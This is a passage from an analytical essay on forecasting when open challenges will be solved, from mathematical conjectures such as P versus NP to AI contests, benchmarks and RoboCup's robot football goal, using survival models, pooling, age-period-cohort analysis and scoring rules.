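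Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is milder for someone who makes many forecasts. If two methods often disagree, the outcomes of the disputed cases, taken as a class, will show that at least one method is wrong. Suppose one method gives each of twenty challenges a 23% chance of being solved within ten years and another gives each a 57% chance. The first predicts about 5 solutions and the second about 11, so the actual count would usually discredit one of them. RoboCup's outcome alone would be compatible with both methods, whether or not the challenge was solved.

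### Which challenges get into the record

A well-chosen class can still have a misleading record. AI Impacts collected conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several biases this might cause. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, and they may remember very recent solutions better. Especially hard conjectures may also be better known because they are hard.

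These biases work in different directions. Among 100 century-old conjectures with a true hazard of 1% a year, about 63 will have been solved and 37 will still be open. If people have forgotten half of the open ones, the hazard will appear to be 1.5%.

Conjectures often become famous because they are hard, and this has the opposite effect. Hisano and Sornette write that a conjecture is likely to be recorded only if it has resisted attempts or played a distinguished role in mathematics. Suppose the true hazard is 5% a year, but conjectures enter the list only after staying open for 20 years. The average lifetime on the list will then be 40 years, twice the true average. The list will also show no solutions before age 20 and a 5% hazard afterwards, so a constant hazard will seem to rise. Similarly, a hazard that falls with age could look constant. This may partly explain why studies of conjectures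 found so little sign of a Lindy effect. Hisano and Sornette reduce the problem by excluding lifetimes under 20 years, but this also removes the ages at which a Lindy effect should be easiest to see.

The standard correction is to count each conjecture only from the date it became well known. That date would be hard to establish for most of them.

Declared contests have a different bias, because sponsors choose the goals. Sponsors rarely offer a prize for something that machines can already do or that looks hopeless, so how long a contest lasts depends partly on how distant a goal its sponsor prefers. If sponsors have come to prefer goals a few years away, contests would have become shorter even without faster progress.

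The makers of recent benchmarks often test candidate questions on current models and drop those the models answer correctly. Suppose a model has no chance of answering 500 of 1,000 candidate questions and a 50% chance of answering each of the others. One round of testing leaves about 750 questions, all of which the model has just failed. If it tries them again, it will get about 125 right, or 17%, without having improved.

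Filtering also changes what a challenge's age means. The Fredkin Prize's goal, beating the world chess champion, did not depend on how weak the programs of 1980 were. A filtered benchmark is set just beyond what the best models of its day can do, so its lifetime mostly measures how long models take to improve by a small amount. A benchmark's questions can also change after its release. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites Dynabench, whose questions people keep updating to defeat current models, as an example of a design that may resist saturation.

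### One solver, many solutions

Pooling is also less informative when the same progress helps solve several challenges. Language models trained to reason met the criteria of both ARC-AGI-1 and the International Mathematical Olympiad challenge within a year. These count as two solutions in the record, but much of the progress behind them was the same.

If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n challenges are worth only

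n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating their average rate. With a correlation of 0.1, the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics are worth about nine. No list, however long, would be worth more than ten. The share of these problems solved in six months of 2026, 32%, would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if they were independent, but 15 with this correlation. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for open problems.

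The larger error matters for estimating how many such problems will be solved in a typical six months. It doesn't cast doubt on the 32% itself, because djbinder counted the solutions. A hundred problems measure the strength of the 2026 solvers quite well, but give only one example of what a new generation of solvers can do.

Rebaudo, Lin and Müller (2021), in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, discuss a kind of exchangeability that suits this situation. It applies to tables in which the same units recur, as when several models try the same list of problems. A forecaster who can reorder the rows and the columns separately without losing information can write the result of model i on problem j as

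xᵢⱼ = f(θ, ξᵢ, ηⱼ, ζᵢⱼ)

Here θ stands for whatever affects all the results, ξᵢ for the model's strength, ηⱼ for the problem's difficulty and ζᵢⱼ for luck in that attempt. In Adamczewski and Bloom's trial, five models each made one attempt at 68 conjectures, which gives 340 results but only five values of ξ. Testing more conjectures would give better estimates of those five strengths, but learning how much strength varies between models would require testing more models. This version is still simplified, because it ignores the order in which models appear, and later ones tend to be stronger.

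### Age, date and generation

Collecting more challenges would reduce some of these errors, but not one that arises because a challenge's age is the calendar date minus the date it was declared. Age, calendar date and generation (when the challenge was declared) might each affect the hazard, but none can change while the other two stay fixed.

Suppose challenges declared in 2010, 2015 and 2020 all had a hazard of 4% a year in 2020 and 8% in 2025. Each row of the table fits these six numbers exactly. The middle columns show what the hazard is multiplied by for every five years of age, calendar time or later declaration. The last column shows the hazard in 2030 for the same challenges if the effect of the calendar date stops in 2025.

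| Explanation | Age | Calendar date | Later declaration | Hazard in 2030 if progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age makes no difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8% |
| Old challenges are due | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16% |
| Lindy effect | ½ | 4 | ½ | 4% |

Between 2020 and 2025, every challenge ages by five years as the date advances by five years. In each row, the hazard doubles over that period, with the effect of age multiplied by the effect of date giving 1 × 2, 2 × 1 or ½ × 4. In the bottom row, age lowers the hazard, but older challenges also come from an easier generation, so on any one date they are solved as often as new ones. Adding more challenges with the same hazards would not show which row is right, because all three would fit equally well.

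Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, gives a similar example from human health and concludes that no statistical method can separate age, period and cohort effects without outside assumptions. He describes the possible answers as a line, because fixing any one effect determines the other two.

Some forecasts don't depend on which explanation is right. In 2025 all the challenges in the example had the same hazard, so age didn't help predict which would be solved first. If all the trends continue, every explanation also gives a hazard of 16% in 2030. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that straight-line forecasts like this avoid the problem. The explanations give different forecasts only if one of the trends changes, for example if progress in AI slows.

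In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults such as wrong answers or leaked questions. The faulty benchmarks were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also about 21 months older on average. Models may learn to exploit faults as a benchmark ages, or people may have become better at making benchmarks, or they may have had longer to find the faults in old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. Fosse and Winship explain that comparing ages on a single date mixes the effect of age with that of generation, while following one generation over time mixes the effect of age with that of the calendar date.

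Only the straight-line parts of the three effects are impossible to separate. According to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), statisticians have known since at least 1983 that bends and jumps can be separated. The jump in solved mathematics problems in 2026 affected problems of many ages at once, so it is clearly an effect of the date. A Lindy effect that follows the Pareto law also has a recognisable bend, because the hazard halves between ages 1 and 2 but drops by only about 2% between ages 40 and 41. With enough challenges of every age, researchers could look for that bend.

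Separating the effect of a challenge's age from the effects of the year it was posed and the current year can require an assumption, and the choice of assumption can decide the result. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a study of autism that separated the effects of age, birth year and calendar year by imposing a constraint. A critic showed that the same method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

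Fosse and Winship prefer weaker assumptions that give a range instead of a single answer. In the example, suppose that being declared later never raises a challenge's hazard, and that five years of progress multiply the hazard by at most four. Each five years of age must then multiply the hazard by something between ½ and 1, so age itself does not make a challenge more likely to be solved. The first assumption is reasonable if newer challenges start just beyond what current models can do, but it is wrong if sponsors have begun to choose easier goals.

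Fosse and Winship also recommend measuring the causes that the dates stand for. A researcher could replace the calendar date with the amount of computing used for the largest training runs, but that amount has grown so steadily that it would be almost as hard to separate from age as the date is.

### Real change or hidden differences

Even if nothing changed from year to year, a falling hazard in pooled data could come from differences between the challenges rather than from their age. In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan studied failures of the air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. On each plane, the failures were consistent with a constant hazard. When he pooled the planes' data, the hazard fell with time since the last failure, because the longer intervals came mostly from the more reliable systems.

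Proschan could look at each plane separately because its air conditioning had failed many times. A challenge falls only once, so researchers have just the pooled curve. The demographers James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard described in 1979 how such a curve depends on hidden differences. They gave each person a fixed "frailty" that multiplies the hazard at every age. If frailty has an average of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, then

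hazard of the group = λ(t) / (1 + σ²Λ(t))

where λ(t) is the hazard of a case with average frailty, Λ(t) is the area under that hazard up to age t, and σ² is the variance of frailty among new cases. A constant λ gives the gamma mixture for challenges of unknown difficulty, but other combinations can produce exactly the same curve. In each row of the table, half of all challenges are solved within ten years and S(t) = 10/(10 + t).

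| Variance of frailty | Average challenge at age 0 | Average challenge at age 40 | Group at age 0 | Group at age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% a year | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% a year | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% a year | 50% | 10% | 2% |

If the challenges have no hidden differences, each one's hazard falls over time, perhaps because people give up on it. If the variance of those differences is 1, each hazard stays constant. If the variance is 2, each challenge becomes steadily easier to solve, but the easy ones are solved so quickly that the group's hazard still falls. All three rows give the same forecast for a challenge about which nothing else is known. They differ on whether that challenge has come any closer to being solved, and data on more lifetimes would not show which row is right.

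Economists face the same difficulty with unemployment. The long-term unemployed find jobs less often, either because long unemployment harms their prospects or because the most employable people found jobs first. In 1982 Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder proved that researchers can separate these two effects if they record some characteristic that multiplies everyone's rate of finding work by a fixed factor.

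For challenges, that characteristic might be a prize. Suppose a prize doubles each challenge's hazard at every age. If there are no hidden differences, the hazard at age 40 will still be twice as high with a prize as without. If the decline comes entirely from hidden differences, as in the middle row, the easy challenges with prizes will have been solved sooner, and by age 40 the hazard among the remaining challenges will be only 1.1 times as high with a prize as without. The method requires that prizes be unrelated to hidden difficulty, which is unlikely when sponsors choose challenges because they are hard.

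Such methods also depend on what researchers assume about the hidden differences. In 1984 James Heckman and Burton Singer showed that the assumed distribution of these differences could greatly change the results of unemployment studies. They proposed estimating the distribution from the data instead, as a small number of types with different hazards. That would be sensible for a list of several hundred problems, but the ten solved contests are too few.

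### Pooling in part

De Finetti thought that forecasters could choose something between pooling everything and pooling nothing. In a passage from 1938 that Rebaudo and colleagues quote, he wrote that exchangeability "can only be considered as a limiting case". Fortini and Petrone relate his example of two coins. If the coins look identical, tosses of one are as informative about the other as its own tosses. If they look completely different, tosses of one may be useless for predicting the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one should still affect predictions about the other, but less strongly.

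This is partial exchangeability, in which challenges of the same kind are interchangeable but the kinds are not. A hierarchical model gives each kind its own hazard rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution. The less data a kind has, the more its estimated rate moves towards the average.

The table does this for the thirteen contests. Its partly pooled rates come from adding two solutions and 29 years to each kind's record. Two solutions in 29 years is close to the overall rate of 7% a year.

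| Kind of contest | Record | Rate on its own | Partly pooled | Fully pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 3 solved in 59 years | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Robots and driving | 2 in 33.5 | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Language | 1 in 37 | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Puzzles and mathematics | 3 in 13.4 | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| Film ratings | 1 in 3 | 33% | 9% | 7% |

Pooling changes the estimate for the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings the most, from 33% to 9% a year, because one solution in three years is very weak evidence of a high rate. The two solutions and 29 years used for pooling are an assumption. A full hierarchical model would use the differences between kinds of challenge to estimate how much to pool, but five kinds are too few to do this well.

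Grouping challenges by kind doesn't remove the effect of the date, either. All the puzzle and mathematics contests date from 2019 or later, so their higher rate might be due to their period rather than their subject. Fortini and Petrone give the example of a drug trial in several hospitals. A researcher may treat the hospitals as exchangeable if they all use the same dose, but if the doses differ, the model should include the dose. A model of challenges should likewise include the date, along with an explicit assumption about how date, age and generation are related.

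### What a pooled rate is worth

Pooling data from before and after a large change in the solvers can produce a useless rate. Combining the 100 most-discussed mathematics problems from 1992 to 2025 with those from the six months in 2026 gives 63 solutions in about 3,440 problem-years, or 1.8% a year. That is twice the average rate of the earlier period and about one fortieth of the later rate. The recent rate deserves far more weight in a forecast for 2027, even though it comes from a much shorter record.

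A pooled rate is more useful for a whole list than for one challenge, because errors about individual challenges partly cancel. If fifty new contests resembled the old ones, about 25 should still be open after six years. The number would probably be between 18 and 32 if their outcomes were independent, or between 8 and 42 if the correlation between them were 0.1.

The more past challenges differ, the less weight a forecaster should give their pooled rate when predicting a single new challenge, and the more weight the new challenge's own age should get. Even a thousand past contests, which would determine the average rate very precisely, might be a poor guide to a new contest if their difficulty varied widely. Suppose a forecaster starts with the contests' rate of 7% a year and the new contest then goes unsolved for twenty years. If contests are so alike that the record should get its full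 weight of ten solutions in 146 years, the estimate falls only to 6%. If they differ so much that the record should count as only one solution in about 15 years, the estimate falls to 3%.

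## How would one forecast a challenge that is still open?

P versus NP and RoboCup's football goal are useful to forecast together because they require such different work. A model could write a proof about P versus NP overnight. RoboCup's founders want humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup holders by 2050, and testing a new idea for that goal requires robots to run, fall over and get up. Both challenges are still open in December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was still waiting for the proof on 24 November, and no robot team has yet played the champions.

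### P versus NP, four ways

P versus NP is 55 years old, counting from 1971. The table applies Gott's rule, the two rates from studies of conjectures, and the rate at which AI and mathematicians solved the most-discussed problems in 2026.

| Model | Median remaining lifetime | Solved within a year | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 55 years | 2% | 15% |
| Conjectures at 1% a year | 69 years | 1% | 10% |
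| Conjectures with a half-life of 117 years | 117 years | 0.6% | 6% |
| Most-discussed problems in 2026 | 11 months | 54% | over 99.9% |

Only the forecast in the first row depends on the problem's age. Dating P versus NP from Gödel's 1956 letter would raise that median to 70 years, and dating it from the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2000 list would lower it to 26. The choice of starting date can therefore change the forecast by a factor of 2.7, while the choice of model can change it by a factor of 130.

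The first three models give fairly similar chances for the next ten years, so a forecast over that period depends little on which of them is used and much more on whether the 2026 rate applies.

### Allowing for harder survivors

That rate comes from 32 solutions among 100 problems in six months. P versus NP is presumably one of the 68 left over, and they are probably harder on average than the 32. The gamma mixture can allow for this. Its setting b has to make 68% of the problems last half a year:

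(b/(b + ½))^a = 0.68

The median remaining lifetime of a survivor is then (b + ½)(2^(1/a) − 1) years. The other setting, a, is smaller when the problems differ more in difficulty.

| a | Median remaining lifetime | Solved within a year | Solved within ten years | Expected solutions among the 68 in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (all equally hard) | 11 months | 54% | over 99.9% | 22 |
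| 1 | 19 months | 39% | 86% | 16 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 years | 31% | 71% | 13 |
| 1/4 | 9.5 years | 21% | 51% | 9 |
| 1/10 | about 520 years | 10% | 26% | 4 |

Every row fits the 32 solutions exactly, but the medians range from 11 months to five centuries. The chance of a solution within a year varies only about fivefold, which is a good reason to quote probabilities for particular dates instead of a median.

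The last column suggests a way to narrow the range, which is to count how many more of the 68 have been solved by June 2027. But better AI models will also raise that count. If it reaches 22, either the survivors were no harder than the others or the models improved enough to make up for the extra difficulty.

Age can be added to this mixture, but it has little effect. At the rates before and during 2026, one year of recent work equalled about 85 years of earlier work, so fifty extra years before 2026 equal about seven months of recent work. With a = 1, a 55-year-old open challenge should have a median remaining time only seven months longer than a five-year-old one, if forecasters would have thought them equally hard at the start. With a = 1/2, the difference is 21 months.

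### A football match needs bodies

RoboCup's goal is 29 years old, so the median date for achieving it under Gott's rule is 2055. Here are the chances of achieving it by two dates, using rates from the earlier sections.

| Source of the rate | Robots win by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3% | 45% |
| Contests declared before 2000 | 3% | 47% |
| All thirteen contests | 8% | 87% |
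| Conjectures at 1% a year | 1% | 21% |
| Most-discussed mathematics problems in 2026 | 54% | almost 100% |

The 54% is implausible. Two full teams of humanoid robots first played each other only in July 2026, when B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. *B-Human '26*, by the winning team (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), gives the area of the largest field in their league as 308 square metres, about 4% of a World Cup pitch, though the RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the match "full-sized".

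Robots also get far fewer attempts than AI agents working on a theorem. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public project in which AI agents ran 5,369 sessions on P versus NP in about twenty hours. B-Human played 15 regular matches at the two tournaments it entered up to July. Computing does help football robots. B-Human used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to teach its robots to walk, kick and stand up. But people still have to test those skills on real robots, including after another robot has knocked them over.

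The software for team play doesn't seem to have been what held robots back. Hasselbring and colleagues write that their system resembles ones that simulated and small wheeled robots used over twenty years ago. The program that decides who takes which position was too slow for eleven players, so they replaced it with a known method that ran about 7,000 times faster, a far larger improvement than a similar replacement could make to hardware such as ankles.

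To measure effort on a challenge that involves robots, a forecaster would need to count robots, hours of testing and new designs as well as computing. Suppose the remaining work would take 24 years at the present pace, half of it on software and half on building and testing robots. Doing the software work ten times faster would cut the total only to about 13 years, and no amount of computing could cut it below 12 unless it also reduced the physical work.

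In 2026, 38 RoboCup teams used robots from the Chinese company Booster Robotics, up from five the year before, according to 北京日报's *北京科技团队问鼎“机器人世界杯”* (2026). The company told Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*, that teams used to build their robots from scratch and can now concentrate on perception and teamwork. That should speed up progress, but we can't treat the increase as a sevenfold rise in effort, because the count includes existing teams that switched robots, such as B-Human.

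### How far along is RoboCup?

Milestones should help here, because the organisers wrote some down well in advance. RoboCup Humanoid League's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) scheduled games against amateur humans for 2030, games against junior champions for 2035, and full matches under FIFA rules for 2040. The 2026 match had eleven players a side, 14 years ahead of the roadmap. But its 308-square-metre field would be about 22 metres long at normal proportions, and the roadmap's target was 20 metres by 2020. A forecaster could call the project far ahead of schedule based on team size, or several years behind based on field size.

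People who work on RoboCup mostly doubted that it would meet its goal of robots beating humans by 2050. In *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023) surveyed 39 of them. The respondents' median date for the first full match between humans and robots was 2040. When asked who would win in 2050, 27 chose the humans, eight the robots and four a draw. They ranked locomotion as the most important problem and also the hardest.

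Eight of the 39 respondents picked the robots, but that doesn't mean the robots had a 21% chance, because someone who gave them 40% would still have picked the humans. The survey also came before most teams could buy a capable robot. Still, the respondents knew much more about the task than how old it was, and they were less optimistic than the forecast from Gott's rule.

### News about the problem

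Most evidence about P versus NP is less clear than a roadmap. Partial results are encouraging but common. ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 important problems as open with some special cases solved. Suppose about half of all open problems have such results. Even if every problem solved next year had them, a problem with them would be only about twice as likely to be solved that year as the average open problem.

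The proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 23 November are much rarer evidence. They settle Leslie Valiant's conjecture that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson says researchers have considered this a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of n.

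Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ rose from 95% to 96% on this news. It had earlier fallen from 97% to 95%, after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems in NP take exponentially long to solve. These figures are about what the answer is, not when it will come, and he offers no date ("Who the hell knows?"). The two results moved his confidence in opposite directions, but both should make an early solution seem more likely, because they show AI systems settling questions close to P versus NP.

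There are also specific reasons to expect a long wait. Mathematicians have proved three theorems that each rule out a family of methods for settling P versus NP. In June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said nobody had a workable line of attack, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). He advised people to begin with a much easier question, whether a standard problem called SAT can be solved in quadratic time, but said they would fail there too. Aaronson thinks the November proofs should avoid one of the three obstacles these theorems pose, but he couldn't yet explain how they get round an algebraic version of another.

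Measures of activity are less useful. The agents that Maier describes had proved 457 lemmas after twenty hours, and a proof-checking program had accepted all of them. But nobody knows whether a proof about P versus NP needs any of these lemmas, or how many more it would take, so we can't use the count to estimate how much work remains.

### Scores and expert ratings

A model's score on similar tasks can overstate its chances on an open problem if those tasks are known to be solvable. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, for a total of $36, and a system built on it answered nine. The same model had resolved only two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open Erdős problems, on a budget of $300 per problem. Much of the difference must come from First Proof's choice of problems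 with short solutions, and a forecaster can't know whether P versus NP has one.

Epoch AI asked mathematicians to rate each problem in its collection of open problems. According to *FrontierMath*, they judged how notable a solution would be and how many people had seriously tried to find one. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success, and their answers ranged from a few weeks to ten years. The mathematicians stressed that these guesses were "quite possibly, no better than noise".

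The results so far are a small test of the notability ratings. By the summer of 2026, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. One would expect this if the ratings track difficulty. But even if they were unrelated to difficulty, all three solutions would come from the less notable half about one time in eight.

One problem from the second-highest of the four tiers was also solved quickly. It asks for a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23. When Epoch AI released the first version of its list, the models it tried showed little promise on any of the problems. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a team working with AI had solved the M23 problem by 11 August. A score of zero in early 2026 was therefore poor evidence of what would be solved by that summer.

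### Models and challenges on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to make scores on different benchmarks comparable. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits a curve of the form

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α says how sharply the score rises as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the scores determine both scales, and a forecaster can extend the trend in C until it reaches the level needed.

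Suppose α is 0.1 and the best models gain 15 points a year. A model that is 30 points short of a benchmark's difficulty scores about 5%, and its successors should reach 50% in two years. If the model scores 40% on another benchmark of the same age, its successors should reach 50% there in about three months, though a forecast based on age alone would be the same for both benchmarks.

An unsolved conjecture is harder to place on such a scale, because every attempt on it has failed. Suppose a model makes twenty independent attempts and they all fail. Its chance per attempt is then probably below 14%, so the conjecture is at least 18 points above the model on the same invented scale. The gap could be 20 points or 500. One success is enough to solve a conjecture, so a model could solve it long before its typical attempt succeeds. At 5% per attempt, twenty more attempts would have a better than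 even chance of solving it.

For RoboCup, an index built from written tests would mainly measure the part of the work that is already moving fastest.

### Choosing weights

A forecaster who can't decide between two models can average the probabilities they give for each date, rather than their medians. For P versus NP, the two models might be the old rate of 1% a year and the gamma mixture with a = 1/2.

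The old rate describes mathematics in 2026 very poorly. It is still useful for the possibility that the methods that solved the other problems can't solve P versus NP, and that a solution will have to wait for a new idea, as solutions did in the past.

| Weight on the 2026 mixture | Solved within a year | Solved within ten years | Median remaining lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 22% | 52 years |
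| 50% | 16% | 40% | 22 years |
| 80% | 25% | 59% | 5 years |

A weight of one half seems fair. Understanding AI reports that an OpenAI researcher said in the summer that the company had tried the Millennium problems without success. AI has since helped to solve two of them, so an early failure is no reason to dismiss the others. The proofs about VP and VNP support a higher weight, and the three known obstacles support a lower one. With a weight of one half, the chance of a solution is about 16% by the end of 2027 and about 40% by the end of 2036.

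These weights should change as time passes. If P versus NP is still open after a year, the mixture will have predicted worse than the old rate, so its weight falls from 50% to 41%. The mixture's own forecast for the following year also falls, from 31% to 19%. The combined chance for the next year then drops from 16% to 8%, unless better models give a reason to raise it again. Under Gott's rule, adding one year to 55 lowers the forecast far less.

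For RoboCup, one might give 50% of the weight to the rate for contests from before 2000, 30% to the rate for all thirteen contests, and 20% to the survey, counted roughly as a 21% chance. This gives a 54% chance that robots win by the end of 2050. The rate for all thirteen contests gets some weight because AI may speed up robot design as well as software. The organisers are aiming for a match in 2050, so robots that are good enough in 2045 might have to wait for a match. That makes the yearly rates less meaningful than the total chance by 2050.

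### Scoring the forecast later

A forecast must state what would count as a solution before anyone can score it. For P versus NP, it should predict when a proof will be published, because nobody can check a secret proof. Basu and Sabin report rumours that AI models have already made mathematical discoveries too dangerous to publish. A proof that P equals NP would be dangerous because it could lead to fast ways of breaking widely used encryption. A company that had proved that P does not equal NP would have little reason to hide it.

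The forecaster should also state how much human help is allowed. Epoch AI first recorded M23 as solved by humans, because the team couldn't separate its own ideas from the AI's. A month later it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI had been essential but hadn't worked alone. A bet on "solved by AI" could therefore have been disputed unless the rule on human help had been written down in January.

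The Brier score is a simple way to grade a forecast of whether a challenge will be solved by a fixed date. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for solved and 0 for still open, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast for P versus NP by the end of 2027 | Score if still open | Score if solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 16% | 0.03 | 0.71 |
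| 54% | 0.29 | 0.21 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 16% gets the best expected score by stating 16%. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.134 for stating 16%, 0.157 for 1% and 0.28 for 54%.

One can score a whole survival curve by taking the logarithm of the probability it assigned to a solution in the year the challenge was solved. If the challenge is still open, one uses the logarithm of S(t) instead, so right-censored cases count too. If P versus NP is open at the end of 2036, the old 1% rate will score −0.1, the equal mix −0.5, and the 2026 rate, applied unchanged, −7.7.

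The result on one problem can't show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky, so it would be better to forecast all 68 surviving challenges in the same way and score the forecasts together. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes a similar case for a fixed list, which gives a "denominator" against which to count AI's successes. RoboCup has no such list, and few people want to wait until 2050 to score a forecast. But forecasters can be scored much sooner on the roadmap's earlier milestones, beginning with whether robots can give a team of human amateurs a competitive game by 2030.
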